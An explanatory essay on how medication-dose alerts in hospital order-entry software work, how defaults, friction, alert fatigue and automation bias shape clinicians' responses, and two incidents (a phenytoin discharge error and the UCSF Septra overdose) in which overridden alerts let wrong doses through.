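# Defaults and friction in clinical AI alerts about medication doses

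## How a dose alert works and what its designer decides

A dose alert is a warning on a clinician's screen that an ordered dose, frequency or duration looks wrong for the patient. It comes from clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings while they work. The alert usually appears in the order entry system, the part of the electronic health record where clinicians order drugs and tests. American hospitals began adopting electronic ordering in the 1990s, and a 2009 federal law that tied payments to electronic records made it widespread, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023). Most dose alerts still come from rules written by people, though machine-learning models now produce some.

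A clinician has to read a dose alert and act on it before the dose changes, and what the clinician does depends partly on how the screen works. A default is the value or action that takes effect unless the clinician changes it, such as a unit already filled in or the button that the Enter key will press. Friction is effort or time added before an action can go through, such as an extra click, a required typed reason, or a phone call.

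### The path of one order

In a hypothetical case, a child who weighs 20 kg should get 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), or 100 mg in total. The prescriber calculates the total and types 100, but leaves the unit field at its default, mg/kg. The software multiplies 100 mg/kg by 20 kg, and the order becomes 2,000 mg, twenty times the correct dose.

The software compares the order with its stored limits and shows an alert if the dose falls outside them. A mistake is easiest to correct at this point because it exists only on the prescriber's screen. The prescriber can, for example, change mg/kg to mg without involving anyone else.

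Once the prescriber signs, the order goes to the pharmacy. In US hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews each order before anyone dispenses the drug, checking the dose against the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. A pharmacist who doubts the 2,000 mg dose may not be free to change it. *Quality improvement for parenteral nutrition in hospital* describes how pharmacists handling intravenous feeding orders in one Canadian health region track down the prescriber in person or by secure message. The prescriber must approve any change before preparation starts.

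Not every hospital has a pharmacist check orders before the drug is given. Shermock and colleagues report that in most of Finland, pharmacists reviewed only certain orders, on weekdays and after the fact, so a nurse could give the drug before the review. Helsinki University Hospital had begun to move the review ahead of the dose. After the hospital introduced new decision support software, which some people there had expected to replace pharmacists' reviews, ordering errors rose and became more visible, and doctors and nurses asked for pharmacists to check orders at weekends too.

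The next step is dispensing. On many American wards, the nurse takes the drug from an automated cabinet, which releases routine drugs only after a pharmacist has verified the order. Nurses can take out antidotes, drugs for putting in a breathing tube and other urgent medicines without waiting for that check.

At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes on the patient and the drug to check the patient, drug, dose, time and route against the order, so a mistaken order for 2,000 mg passes. Infusion pumps have their own dose limits, which may catch the error. But in some hospitals the pump now takes its settings straight from the order, which prevents typing errors by the nurse but carries over the prescriber's errors. Administration is the last step and offers few opportunities to intercept an error, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*.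 Once the child has received the drug, staff can only treat the overdose.

### How a rule finds a dose too high

The software converts the order to a single dose in milligrams, multiplies that by the number of doses a day to get a daily total, and compares both figures with stored limits. For a drug dosed by weight, the limit is typically set in milligrams per kilogram, often with a fixed maximum as well.

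Suppose the limit for the invented drug sits 10% above the usual dose. Researchers used that margin when they set infusion-pump limits for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki, to leave prescribers room for rounding, according to *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*. The comparison then runs:

- ordered dose: 100 mg/kg × 20 kg = 2,000 mg
- upper limit: 5 mg/kg × 1.1 × 20 kg = 110 mg

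The order exceeds the limit and the alert fires.

Many dose checks are cruder. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, tests whether order entry systems catch serious errors in orders for adults, such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin. Its *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) classes the excessive-dose check as one that depends on the drug and the order, not on the individual patient. Such a check can fail badly for a child. If adults could take up to 2,500 mg of the invented drug, a check against the adult maximum would allow a 2,000 mg order for a child.

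Duke University Hospital built more specific dosing rules for children. Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues (2011), in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, describe "dosing regions", each a set of patient characteristics that determines the dose of a given drug. A region can use up to six characteristics: the reason for treatment, the ward, age since birth, age since conception, the weight to use for dosing, and whether the kidneys are impaired. For example, one region for the antibiotic ampicillin gives 75 mg/kg every six hours to a child under 27 kg with meningitis. At 27 kg, where that formula reaches about 2 g, the rule switches to a flat 2 g. By July 2009 the hospital had more than 2,300 regions covering 375 drugs. The software displays a dose when exactly one region fits the patient. If none or several fit, the prescriber types a dose by hand.

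The kidneys clear many drugs, so a normal dose can build up when they work badly. At Duke the prescriber marks the kidneys as impaired or not. Other systems read the laboratory result directly, and the rule engine in *OntoPharma* uses the most recent filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* describes a doctor who ordered an ordinary dose of the allergy drug cetirizine, 0.25 mL twice a day, for a five-year-old with severely impaired kidneys. The software intercepted the order and recommended 0.125 mL once a day, a quarter of the daily amount ordered.

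A dose alert depends on the recorded facts being right. In *Weighty Mistake*, a case report on the US patient-safety website PSNet, staff recorded a toddler's weight as 25 kg when it was 25 lb, or 11.3 kg. The child went home on 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day, about double the right dose. That dose would have been normal for a 25 kg child, so a weight-based check would not have flagged it. The girl's mother, a medical student, noticed the error. Duke tried to catch such errors by warning prescribers when a weight fell outside the 3rd to 97th percentile on growth charts, or when it had changed by around 10% since the last entry.

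Rules also have gaps. *OntoPharma* adds up doses of the same ingredient given by different routes, but leaves out drugs ordered "as needed". The review *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* cites a dose-range system that detected 54.1% of dosing errors, and 60.3% after customisation. So the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a dose is right. But Ferranti and colleagues found that front-line users at Duke expected the computer to prevent any bad decision, and had to teach them to keep thinking about each dose.

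An AI alert comes from a model that has learned from many past records which orders look unusual or mistaken for a particular patient, whereas a rule-based alert applies limits that somebody wrote down (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024, *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*). The two may look the same on screen, but an AI alert often has no single limit behind it that a pharmacist could look up and correct.

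### The same order on four screens

A passive alert shows its warning without interrupting work or requiring a response. A soft stop interrupts, but the clinician can dismiss it on their own, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician changes it or another person steps in. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018) describes a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist as the typical way past a hard stop.

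| Alert | What the prescriber sees | Pressing Enter at once | What it takes to order 2,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Red text beside the dose: "above limit of 110 mg" | Sends 2,000 mg to the pharmacy | Nothing extra |
| Soft stop, "continue" preselected | A box with two buttons, "continue" (highlighted) and "change to 100 mg" | Sends 2,000 mg to the pharmacy | One keystroke |
| Soft stop, corrected dose preselected | The same box, with "change to 100 mg" highlighted | Changes the order to 100 mg | Moving to "continue" and pressing it |
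| Hard stop | A box with no "continue" button and the pharmacist's number | Sends nothing | A call, and the pharmacist's agreement |

The two soft stops have the same words and the same buttons, and a prescriber who reads the box can choose either option in a second or two on both. If the prescriber does not read it, the preselected button determines whether 100 mg or 2,000 mg goes forward. Preselecting the correction is risky, though, because the software needs the right weight and often the right diagnosis to offer a correct dose. If one of those is wrong, the quick keystroke introduces an error where there may have been none.

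Studies use "hard stop" to mean different things, so readers should check each study's definition. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which includes many alerts defined above as soft stops. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found the term used in the studies it reviewed both for a required click and for an actual restriction.

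### Accept, override, escalate

A clinician accepts an alert by following its advice and changing or cancelling the order, and overrides it by letting the flagged order stand. Escalating means passing the order to another person, such as a pharmacist or senior doctor, before it takes effect. In the case so far, the alert is correct, so accepting it gives the child 100 mg and overriding it sends a twentyfold overdose on to the next step.

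In a different case, the prescriber correctly orders 100 mg for the same 20 kg child, but someone has mistaken the 20 for pounds and entered the weight as 9 kg. The software calculates a dose of about 11 mg/kg and fires an alert. Accepting the alert's suggestion would cut the dose to 45 mg, less than half of what the child needs. The right response is to override the alert and correct the weight.

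False alarms can occur even when no one has made a mistake. Ferranti and colleagues note that children in intensive care or having bone marrow transplants often receive doses that could severely harm other children. A limit set for children in general will flag those orders even though they are correct.

Some evidence on how often overrides are reasonable comes from primary care warnings about drug combinations, not doses. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The rest included combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, and interpreting it requires knowing how many of the alerts were correct.

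Escalation is often the safe choice when the prescriber is unsure. A pharmacist who asks why a 20 kg child needs 2,000 mg will probably settle the matter with that one question. But if the alert is plainly correct, the call takes two people's time for something the prescriber could have fixed alone. If the alert is false, the child waits for a drug that was ordered correctly, and in an emergency the wait can do harm. The second person can also be wrong, particularly if they are looking at the same wrong weight.

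### What the designer sets, and who that is

The designer chooses the threshold at which the alert fires, which option it preselects, what response it requires, whether there is a delay, and how to involve a second person.

A tight threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more good orders. These interruptions contribute to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many of them, especially irrelevant ones. With a threshold of 110 mg, the invented alert would catch a doubled dose. Duke chose a looser trigger for doses typed by hand. The software compared each one with the lowest and highest doses that any region for that drug allowed. This check would still catch 100 mg/kg for most drugs, but it might miss a doubled dose if some sicker group of children legitimately receives that much.

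Preselection begins before any alert appears. The physician Robert Wachter, in *The Overdose* (2015), points out that when doctors can order in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram, the program must either start with one of them or leave the unit blank and make the doctor choose every time. With a blank field, the prescriber in the invented case could still have made the same mistake, but only by choosing mg/kg.

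An alert can require no response, a click, or a reason that the clinician selects or types, known as a justification requirement. Duke made prescribers enter an out-of-range dose a second time. Its designers preferred this to a typed reason because a prescriber may have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the number. Retyping suits that error better than the one in the invented case, where the prescriber meant to type 100 and would type it again. Requiring the total in milligrams would suit this second error better, since few people could type 2,000 for a small child without noticing.

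A delay might be a "continue" button that stays inactive for a few seconds, or the wait for someone to answer the phone. It slows correct orders as well as incorrect ones, which is one reason designers tend to limit hard stops. The Leapfrog Group advises hospitals to use them infrequently, for orders that are never acceptable, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal canal. Few high doses are in that category.

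The designer can also send the alert to someone other than the prescriber. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes DoseChecker, a program that screened orders for drugs affected by kidney function and alerted pharmacists. The pharmacists contacted doctors about 1,163 of the 2,859 orders it flagged, so the other 1,696 alerts did not interrupt a doctor.

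A dose alert rarely has a single designer. Software vendors build the screens and decide which settings a hospital can change, and other companies sell the drug rules. According to ASHP (2015), the professional society of American hospital pharmacists, hospitals usually have little freedom to change the wording or severity of ready-made alerts. Within those limits, a hospital committee makes many of the decisions. The Boston network that Slight and colleagues studied drew its roughly 5,000 interaction rules from commercial sources, and its own committee reviewed and approved them. At Duke, 15 paediatric pharmacists defined the dosing criteria, and the vendor helped rebuild the software around them. A US pharmacy manager in *Finding the 'sweet spot' between customisation and workflows when optimising ePrescribing systems* described separate adult, paediatric and oncology committees, with another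 level of governance above them.

US government guidance, ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), recommends that the clinicians most affected by these tools develop and approve them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes one hospital where clinicians wanted highly sensitive interrupting alerts only for critical situations, but those who governed the system wanted them everywhere, which led to too many alerts.

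The individual prescriber has the least say over the alert's design but enters much of the information used to check the dose. At Duke, the prescriber chose the dosing weight, recorded whether the patient's kidneys were impaired, and picked the reason for treatment from a list. A wrong entry in any of those fields could change the dose limit that triggered the alert.

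## Why defaults and friction should change clinicians' responses

People tend to keep what someone has preselected, even in decisions that matter a lot to them, so the dose that software fills in may affect what clinicians prescribe even though they can change it in a second or two. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite a company pension plan that 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default and 50% when they had to sign up. Researchers usually offer three explanations: keeping the default saves effort, the default looks like a recommendation, or it becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives. Each explanation has different implications for the design of an order screen.

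### Three reasons to leave a dose alone

Suppose the screen opens with 5 mg/kg already filled in for the invented drug, but this child's kidneys work badly and the right dose is 2.5 mg/kg.

If effort is what matters, the prescriber leaves 5 mg/kg because changing it means clicking, typing and deciding what the dose should be instead. The wrong dose should then stay in place more often when the prescriber is rushed, and less often when a mistake would obviously be serious. The Center for Advanced Hindsight, a behavioural research group, describes an experiment that roughly fits the second prediction. Doctors worked through order lists with some items already ticked. They removed wrong items that could have had extreme consequences, but left many low-risk ones.

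A prescriber might instead assume that someone competent chose 5 mg/kg for a reason. If so, the default's influence should depend on who the prescriber thinks set it. The default should influence a junior doctor more than a kidney specialist, and a note reading "starting value, not a recommendation" should weaken its influence.

On the reference-point account, the prescriber starts from 5 mg/kg and sees 2.5 mg/kg as a departure that needs justifying. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested this account by asking people to imagine that a builder had fitted their home with one type of light bulb and would swap it for another with no labour charge. In the first experiment, 44% chose the inefficient bulb when it was already installed and 20% when it wasn't. When listing their thoughts, people tended to begin with points in favour of the installed bulb.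 In a later experiment, the researchers told some people to list the points for the other bulb first. The default then shifted choices by 7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, compared with 39 points when people began with the installed bulb. Ratings of how easy the choice was, or of what the builder seemed to want, mostly did not predict who kept the default.

That result may not carry over to alerts. In the experiment that timed them, people spent 43 seconds on average choosing a bulb, whereas a clinician can dismiss an alert in one or two seconds. White and colleagues argue that even the faster deciders in the bulb study were too slow for it to reveal an effect of decision time. In their own experiments, people chose whether to donate to charities or service organisations, sometimes with only two seconds to decide. Defaults clearly affected the quick decisions and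 had little or no effect on the slower ones. This was true even when people didn't know their time was limited.

Donating ten cents is very different from ordering a drug, and there is some contrary evidence. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that people's susceptibility to nudges (changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open) depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. If that is right, a specialist with 2.5 mg/kg in mind will type it however busy the clinic is, and the default will mostly affect prescribers who have no firm view.

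Surgeons' accounts of one default suggest that both effort and trust play a part. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, interviewed 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons at Michigan Medicine. The hospital had cut the default number of doses in opioid prescriptions after tonsil removal from 30 to 12 without announcing it. One trainee said of the hospital's records software, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic". Another said colleagues clicked the default because they were "trying to go quickly between cases". A senior surgeon thought defaults guided the trainees, but denied being guided by them. None of the 16 had noticed the change, and several who had prescribed 12 doses wrongly believed it hadn't affected them. Clinicians' own explanations are therefore weak evidence of why a default works.

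The right remedy depends on why the default affects clinicians' responses. Dinner and colleagues suggest that if effort is the problem, designers should make the default easier to change and set it to what people would choose without one. If people read the default as advice, whoever sets it should either endorse it openly or say that it isn't a recommendation. If it works as a reference point, the designer has to know which option will turn out better, and for a drug dose the better option can vary by patient.

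Scott Halpern, Peter Ubel and David Asch recognised this problem in a 2007 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a summary by Penn Medicine, where two of them worked, they wanted hospitals to use defaults much more deliberately. For example, pharmacies could supply a generic drug unless the doctor ticked "brand necessary", and nurses could remove a urinary catheter after 72 hours unless someone documented a reason to keep it. But they recommended no default for doses, because they thought having to pick a dose would make doctors consider what the patient needed. The drawback is that a prescriber who has to enter every dose can get any of them wrong.

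A default can also make prescribing worse. In a brief on opioid prescriptions, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (LDI, 2018) warned that a default quantity may lead some clinicians to prescribe more than before. It recommended setting the default at the lowest quantity already in use. That makes sense for opioid tablets, many of which patients never take, but a low default dose of an antibiotic could leave an infection undertreated.

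### How large the effects are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making people opt out of an option instead of opting in raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two went the other way.

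Two raters also judged how much each study's design relied on each of the three explanations. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, while ease made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about the finding on ease because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so it is weak evidence that an extra click makes no difference.

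The 27 points are the gap between two opposite defaults, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital replaced a preselected dose with a blank field. White and colleagues describe an organ-donation experiment that tested both defaults and no default. The share who agreed to donate was 82% when donating was the default, 79% with no default, and 42% when not donating was the default. Nearly all the difference came from the default of not donating, and removing the default of donating would have lowered agreement by only 3 points.

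Estimates for nudges in general are much more contested. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also found moderate publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction, and the average fell to 0.04. The average for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, so the average effect of these nudges could be anywhere from nothing to fairly large.

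Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to both averages. They see no point in averaging data on bedtime text messages to teenagers with data on a cafeteria that served some customers 50% more pasta. They consider it obvious that some nudges, including organ-donation defaults, have large effects. Maier and colleagues had also said that some nudges might work.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to a statistical assumption. The corrections that bring the average close to zero assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around that average. But 91% of the published effects are positive, so these corrections imply that many negative effects went unpublished. An analysis of the positive results alone, with its own correction for bias, gives an average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is evidence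 against the view that nudges never work, but it doesn't show how often they fail, because the analysis leaves out the failures.

Economists have compared nudge trials published in academic journals with those run by two large American "nudge units" for public agencies. On average, the nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. Part of the gap arises because small trials are more likely to be published when they find large effects. Many of the nudge units' trials tested reworded letters and emails, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of preselecting a dose.

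A hospital can get better evidence of a default's effect by changing it and then changing it back. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* describes a study that did this with a blood test, the platelet count after a transfusion. Doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before it became the default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% after the setting was changed back. That rise and fall is hard to explain by anything other than the default, although ordering a blood test is a simpler decision than choosing a dose.

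### How many alerts are right

Preselection matters most when clinicians don't read the alert, and whether reading seems worthwhile depends on how often alerts are right. Suppose clinicians write 1,000 orders and 10 have the wrong dose. A check with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of those 10. If its specificity is also 90%, it flags 99 of the 990 correct orders too. Clinicians then see 108 alerts, of which 9 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

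| Wrong orders per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% | 9 | about 5 | 64% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.5% | 0.9 | about 5 | 15% |

Correct orders outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 and trigger most alerts, so catching the tenth error barely changes the result, while raising specificity to 99.5% changes it a great deal. Loosening the dose limit usually won't raise specificity that far without missing more errors, so designers need a check that better separates correct orders from wrong ones, for example by using the patient's diagnosis.

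The same arithmetic applies to AI alerts. A developer could truthfully call the first check in the table 90% accurate even though eleven out of twelve of its alerts would be wrong. The last row shows why a model that did well in one hospital may do worse in another where prescribers make fewer mistakes.

Override rates can be high even when clinicians respond correctly. AHRQ, the US agency behind the PSNet website, notes that doctors override computerised alerts up to 95% of the time. With the first check, a clinician who handled every alert perfectly would still override 92% of them.

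### When an alert is worth reading

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the other considerations fit together. Close reading pays when:

chance the alert is right × chance that reading averts harm × size of harm > cost in time

We can compare the harm with the reading time by asking how much time a clinician would give up to prevent the harm. Suppose a clinician would give up ten minutes to prevent a minor harm, reading an alert takes 30 seconds, and reading a correct alert has an even chance of preventing the harm. If one alert in twelve is correct, reading an alert is worth 1/12 × 1/2 × 600 seconds, or 25 seconds, which is slightly less than the time it takes. If 64% of alerts are correct, reading one is worth more than three minutes.

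The answer is different for a grave harm. If preventing it is worth 100 hours of work, reading an alert is worthwhile even when only one in twelve is right, because each reading is worth about four hours. But clinicians often can't tell which kind of alert has appeared without reading it. If an alert about a slightly rounded dose looks the same as one about a twentyfold overdose, they will treat both like the usual alert, which is probably trivial. This is a good reason to make the most dangerous doses look different on the screen.

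Reading an alert is more likely to prevent harm if the message makes the mistake clear. It is less likely to make a difference if a pharmacist will also check the order, because the pharmacist might catch the error anyway. A prescriber who relies on the pharmacist's check may be right about most orders, but the pharmacist may be relying on the prescriber in the same way.

Thirty seconds spent reading an alert matter more when another patient is getting worse. The clinician also has to make the effort to read it, while the patient suffers any harm from a missed warning, so even a conscientious clinician may stop reading sooner than the patient would want.

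In this model, making alerts harder to override gives clinicians very little incentive to read them. Suppose an override requires a typed reason that takes ten seconds. A clinician who reads a false alert carefully still has to type the reason, because overriding is the right response. Reading saves the ten seconds only when the alert is right and the clinician changes the order instead. If one alert in twelve is right, reading saves an average of less than a second per alert.

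In the other eleven cases, the clinician has spent ten seconds justifying a correct order and has less time for the next order. The obvious way to save time is to type a full stop instead of a reason, or to pick the first reason on the list. The clinician then dismisses the alert without thinking, just as before, and may read the next alert even less closely to make up the time. If overriding becomes hard enough, the easiest response may be to accept the alert unread, which changes a correct order eleven times out of twelve.

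Friction is more likely to make prescribers think when the easiest way past it requires them to use the information that matters, for example by typing the total dose in milligrams.

Friction changes what people do. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* combined 40 results from studies that added friction, which some researchers call "sludge", and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. Removing friction had an average effect of 0.29. Changing the effort a choice required had the largest average effect, at 0.52, but results varied so much that none of these averages reliably predicts the effect of a particular screen.

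But a change in orders doesn't prove that anyone thought harder. Grouse, Waung and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral "nudges" in the electronic health record to reduce waste and misuse*, describe how the University of California, San Francisco made it harder to order a blood test for free phenytoin, the part of an epilepsy drug that isn't bound to proteins in the blood. The test is expensive and slow, and most patients need only the ordinary phenytoin test. The hospital moved the free test from its own order to a panel where it was unticked and the ordinary test was already ticked. The ordinary test's share of orders rose from 92% to 100%. Some patients need the free test, though, and Grouse and colleagues couldn't tell whether doctors had stopped ordering it for them too.

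### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue could arise because clinicians have too much to deal with at once, or because they have learned from experience to ignore alerts. These causes are easy to confuse because both lead to more overrides in a hospital with many alerts.

The overload explanation attributes poor responses to the clinician's workload at that moment. Someone with a full ward, complicated patients and twenty alerts in an hour can't give each alert proper attention. In the model, each minute spent on an alert now displaces more valuable work. Responses to both new and familiar alerts should therefore get worse on busy days and recover on quiet ones. Cutting other work, such as paperwork, should help even if the alerts stay the same.

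Desensitisation builds up over time. A clinician who keeps seeing false alerts comes to expect more of them, so the first term in the model falls. If one alert in twelve is correct, a new doctor's first ten alerts have a 42% chance of all being false. A doctor who then stops reading alerts won't notice the correct ones, so can't learn that the alerts are better than they seemed. Responses should therefore stay poor even on quiet days, and should be worst for alerts that the doctor has seen many times. More staff wouldn't solve this, but removing the least accurate alerts might. Even then, clinicians may need time or prompting before they trust the rest.

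Researchers have tested both explanations against records of how clinicians respond to alerts. The two can also reinforce each other, because an overloaded clinician dismisses more alerts without reading them, and the habit may continue after the busy period ends.

### The risks of trusting an alert

Clinicians can also trust the software too much. Automation bias includes both following wrong advice and missing a problem because the software raised no alarm. Clinicians can develop this bias by learning reasonably from experience. With the first check in the table, 892 of the 1,000 orders trigger no alert, and only one of those is wrong. A prescriber who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance will almost always be right, but will probably look less carefully at the one wrong order.

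Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that many medical AI tools encourage automation bias by giving doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. They would prefer tools that help doctors reason through a case. They did not test this argument in an experiment, but other researchers have measured automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice. If they are right, an alert that displays "change to 100 mg" is riskier than one that shows the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the usual range, because a prescriber can accept the first without checking anything.

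More accurate alerts may reduce fatigue but also increase automation bias. If 64% of alerts are right, clinicians have good reason to take them seriously, but about one in three still flags a correct order. A clinician who has just accepted several correct alerts may not examine the next one closely.

This affects which button a designer should preselect. Suppose clinicians press Enter without reading any of the alerts. If "continue" is the default, all 9 flagged errors go through and the correct orders stay unchanged. If the suggested correction is the default, the software fixes the 9 errors but also changes 99 correct orders. That is better only if an uncorrected error does, on average, more than 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary change. With 99.5% specificity, the software changes only about 5 correct orders, so preselecting the correction is better if an uncorrected error does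 more than about half as much harm as an unnecessary change.

Both calculations assume that the software suggests the right dose whenever it detects a wrong one, but it may not if the recorded weight or diagnosis is wrong. A designer who doubts the suggested dose can leave both buttons unselected, so pressing Enter does nothing. The clinician then has to choose, which takes a little extra effort on every alert, including the false ones.

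## Incidents in which a default or an overridden alert let a wrong dose through

A resident (a doctor in training) prescribing phenytoin for a 33-year-old man with epilepsy left the software's default frequency in place and overrode the alert that followed. The man went home from hospital with a prescription for three times the intended dose. The case appears with a commentary by Baysari (2013) in *Finding Fault With the Default Alert*, on the website PSNet.

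### Phenytoin three times a day

Another drug, levetiracetam, had controlled the man's epilepsy until he developed a rash and stopped taking it. When his seizures increased, he went into hospital, where doctors controlled them with fosphenytoin, an injected drug that the body turns into phenytoin. They sent him home two days later. The resident's discharge note correctly gave the plan as phenytoin 500 mg once a day, but the prescription was for 500 mg three times a day, a total of 1,500 mg. The software's default frequency for phenytoin was "three times daily", and the resident, who was fairly new to the system, did not notice it.

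The total triggered a dose alert, which the resident overrode. Baysari attributes the override to alert fatigue, which is plausible. But the case report omits the alert's wording and the number of other alerts the resident had seen, so it is unclear whether the resident read the alert and misjudged it or dismissed it unread.

Two pharmacies could still have caught the error. According to the case report, the hospital's pharmacy likely missed or overrode an alert of its own. The man's local pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. A pharmacist there probably couldn't see the discharge note, which would have made the mistake obvious. The man took the higher dose for two days, until his mother noticed that he was having trouble walking and contacted the hospital team. They corrected the prescription, and the harm was temporary.

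The hospital then changed the default to once a day. With that setting, the same oversight would have produced the right prescription for this man, but it could now cause an underdose. If a doctor wants a patient to take phenytoin in three smaller doses and overlooks the default, the patient will get a third of the intended daily amount, and a check for high doses won't catch it.

### An antibiotic dose multiplied by the patient's weight

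In 2013 a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ times his correct dose of the antibiotic Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole). Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the case. The boy had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and he took one Septra pill twice a day at home. He was in hospital for a colonoscopy.

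According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the overdose began when the resident changed an order she had first written in milligrams per kilogram. The pharmacist had told her to make the dose 160 mg, so she typed 160, meaning milligrams. But the software defaulted to the unit last used, so it treated her entry as 160 mg/kg and multiplied it by the boy's weight. Each pill contained 160 mg, so the order came to about 38½ pills, one for each kilogram he weighed.

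The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* attributes the error to a wrong number typed into a single field. In Salber's account, however, the number was correct but the unit was wrong. Typing the dose a second time, as Duke required for out-of-range doses, would therefore not have exposed the error.

An alert appeared, and the resident dismissed it. Unlike the resident in the phenytoin case, she knew the software. According to *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book, she had used it in medical school and then taken UCSF's required ten hours of training. But alerts interrupted her constantly, even when she ordered Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child. In its review of the book, MedCity News reports that senior doctors trained residents to ignore alerts, and quotes a description of the alert she dismissed as "a model of bad design".

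According to *The Pharmacist*, another chapter, the order then went back to the pharmacist, who had to sign off on every order for a child. He got an alert too, and dismissed it. In Lean Blog's 2015 interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, Wachter says the pharmacist was sharing a space the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists while alerts came up on other drugs. The pharmacist had asked for 160 mg and may have thought the new order was the correction he wanted.

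A $7 million robot collected the pills. Wachter thinks a technician filling the order by hand would have stopped about halfway through the jar and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

The nurse who received the pills had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed large to her, according to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), and she thought of checking with the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. She scanned the first pill instead, and the display confirmed the mistaken order and showed that 38 more were due. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then unwrapped the pills and gave them to him.

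The boy later became anxious and mildly confused, and felt numb all over. He had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### Why nobody's doubt stopped the dose

Wachter counts five or six chances to catch the overdose after the resident placed the order. The resident could have called the pharmacist when her alert appeared, and the pharmacist could have called her when he saw his own. They had just been in touch about the order, so a call would have been easy. But neither seems to have doubted the order. The alerts should have given them reason to, though both had learned to dismiss alerts.

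The nurse told Wachter that she knew the order was odd, but "the system around me kept giving me signals that it was right". She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it. Wachter adds that she didn't want to look foolish and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process. The patient was unlikely to object either, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

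To ask for help, the nurse would have had to interrupt a busy colleague on a ward where she was a stranger. Giving the dose was also laborious, because she had to unwrap the pills one by one, but she didn't have to explain herself to anyone. The unwrapping added friction and still didn't make her stop, which weakens Wachter's argument about the technician.

Several checks protect a patient much less when each person relies on the one before. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse would each miss one error in ten if they checked independently. Only one error in 1,000 would get past all three. If the pharmacist and the nurse accepted whatever the doctor had signed, one in ten would get through. The staff at UCSF were somewhere between these extremes, and the barcode scan made the nurse more inclined to accept the order because it looked like independent confirmation.

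The Hospitalist concludes that people kept the dose because almost everyone trusted the software. Such automation bias explains the nurse's behaviour, but alert fatigue better explains why the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed the software's warnings. If the nurse's screen had shown that two people had overridden a dose alert on this order, she would have had a concrete reason to call one of them.

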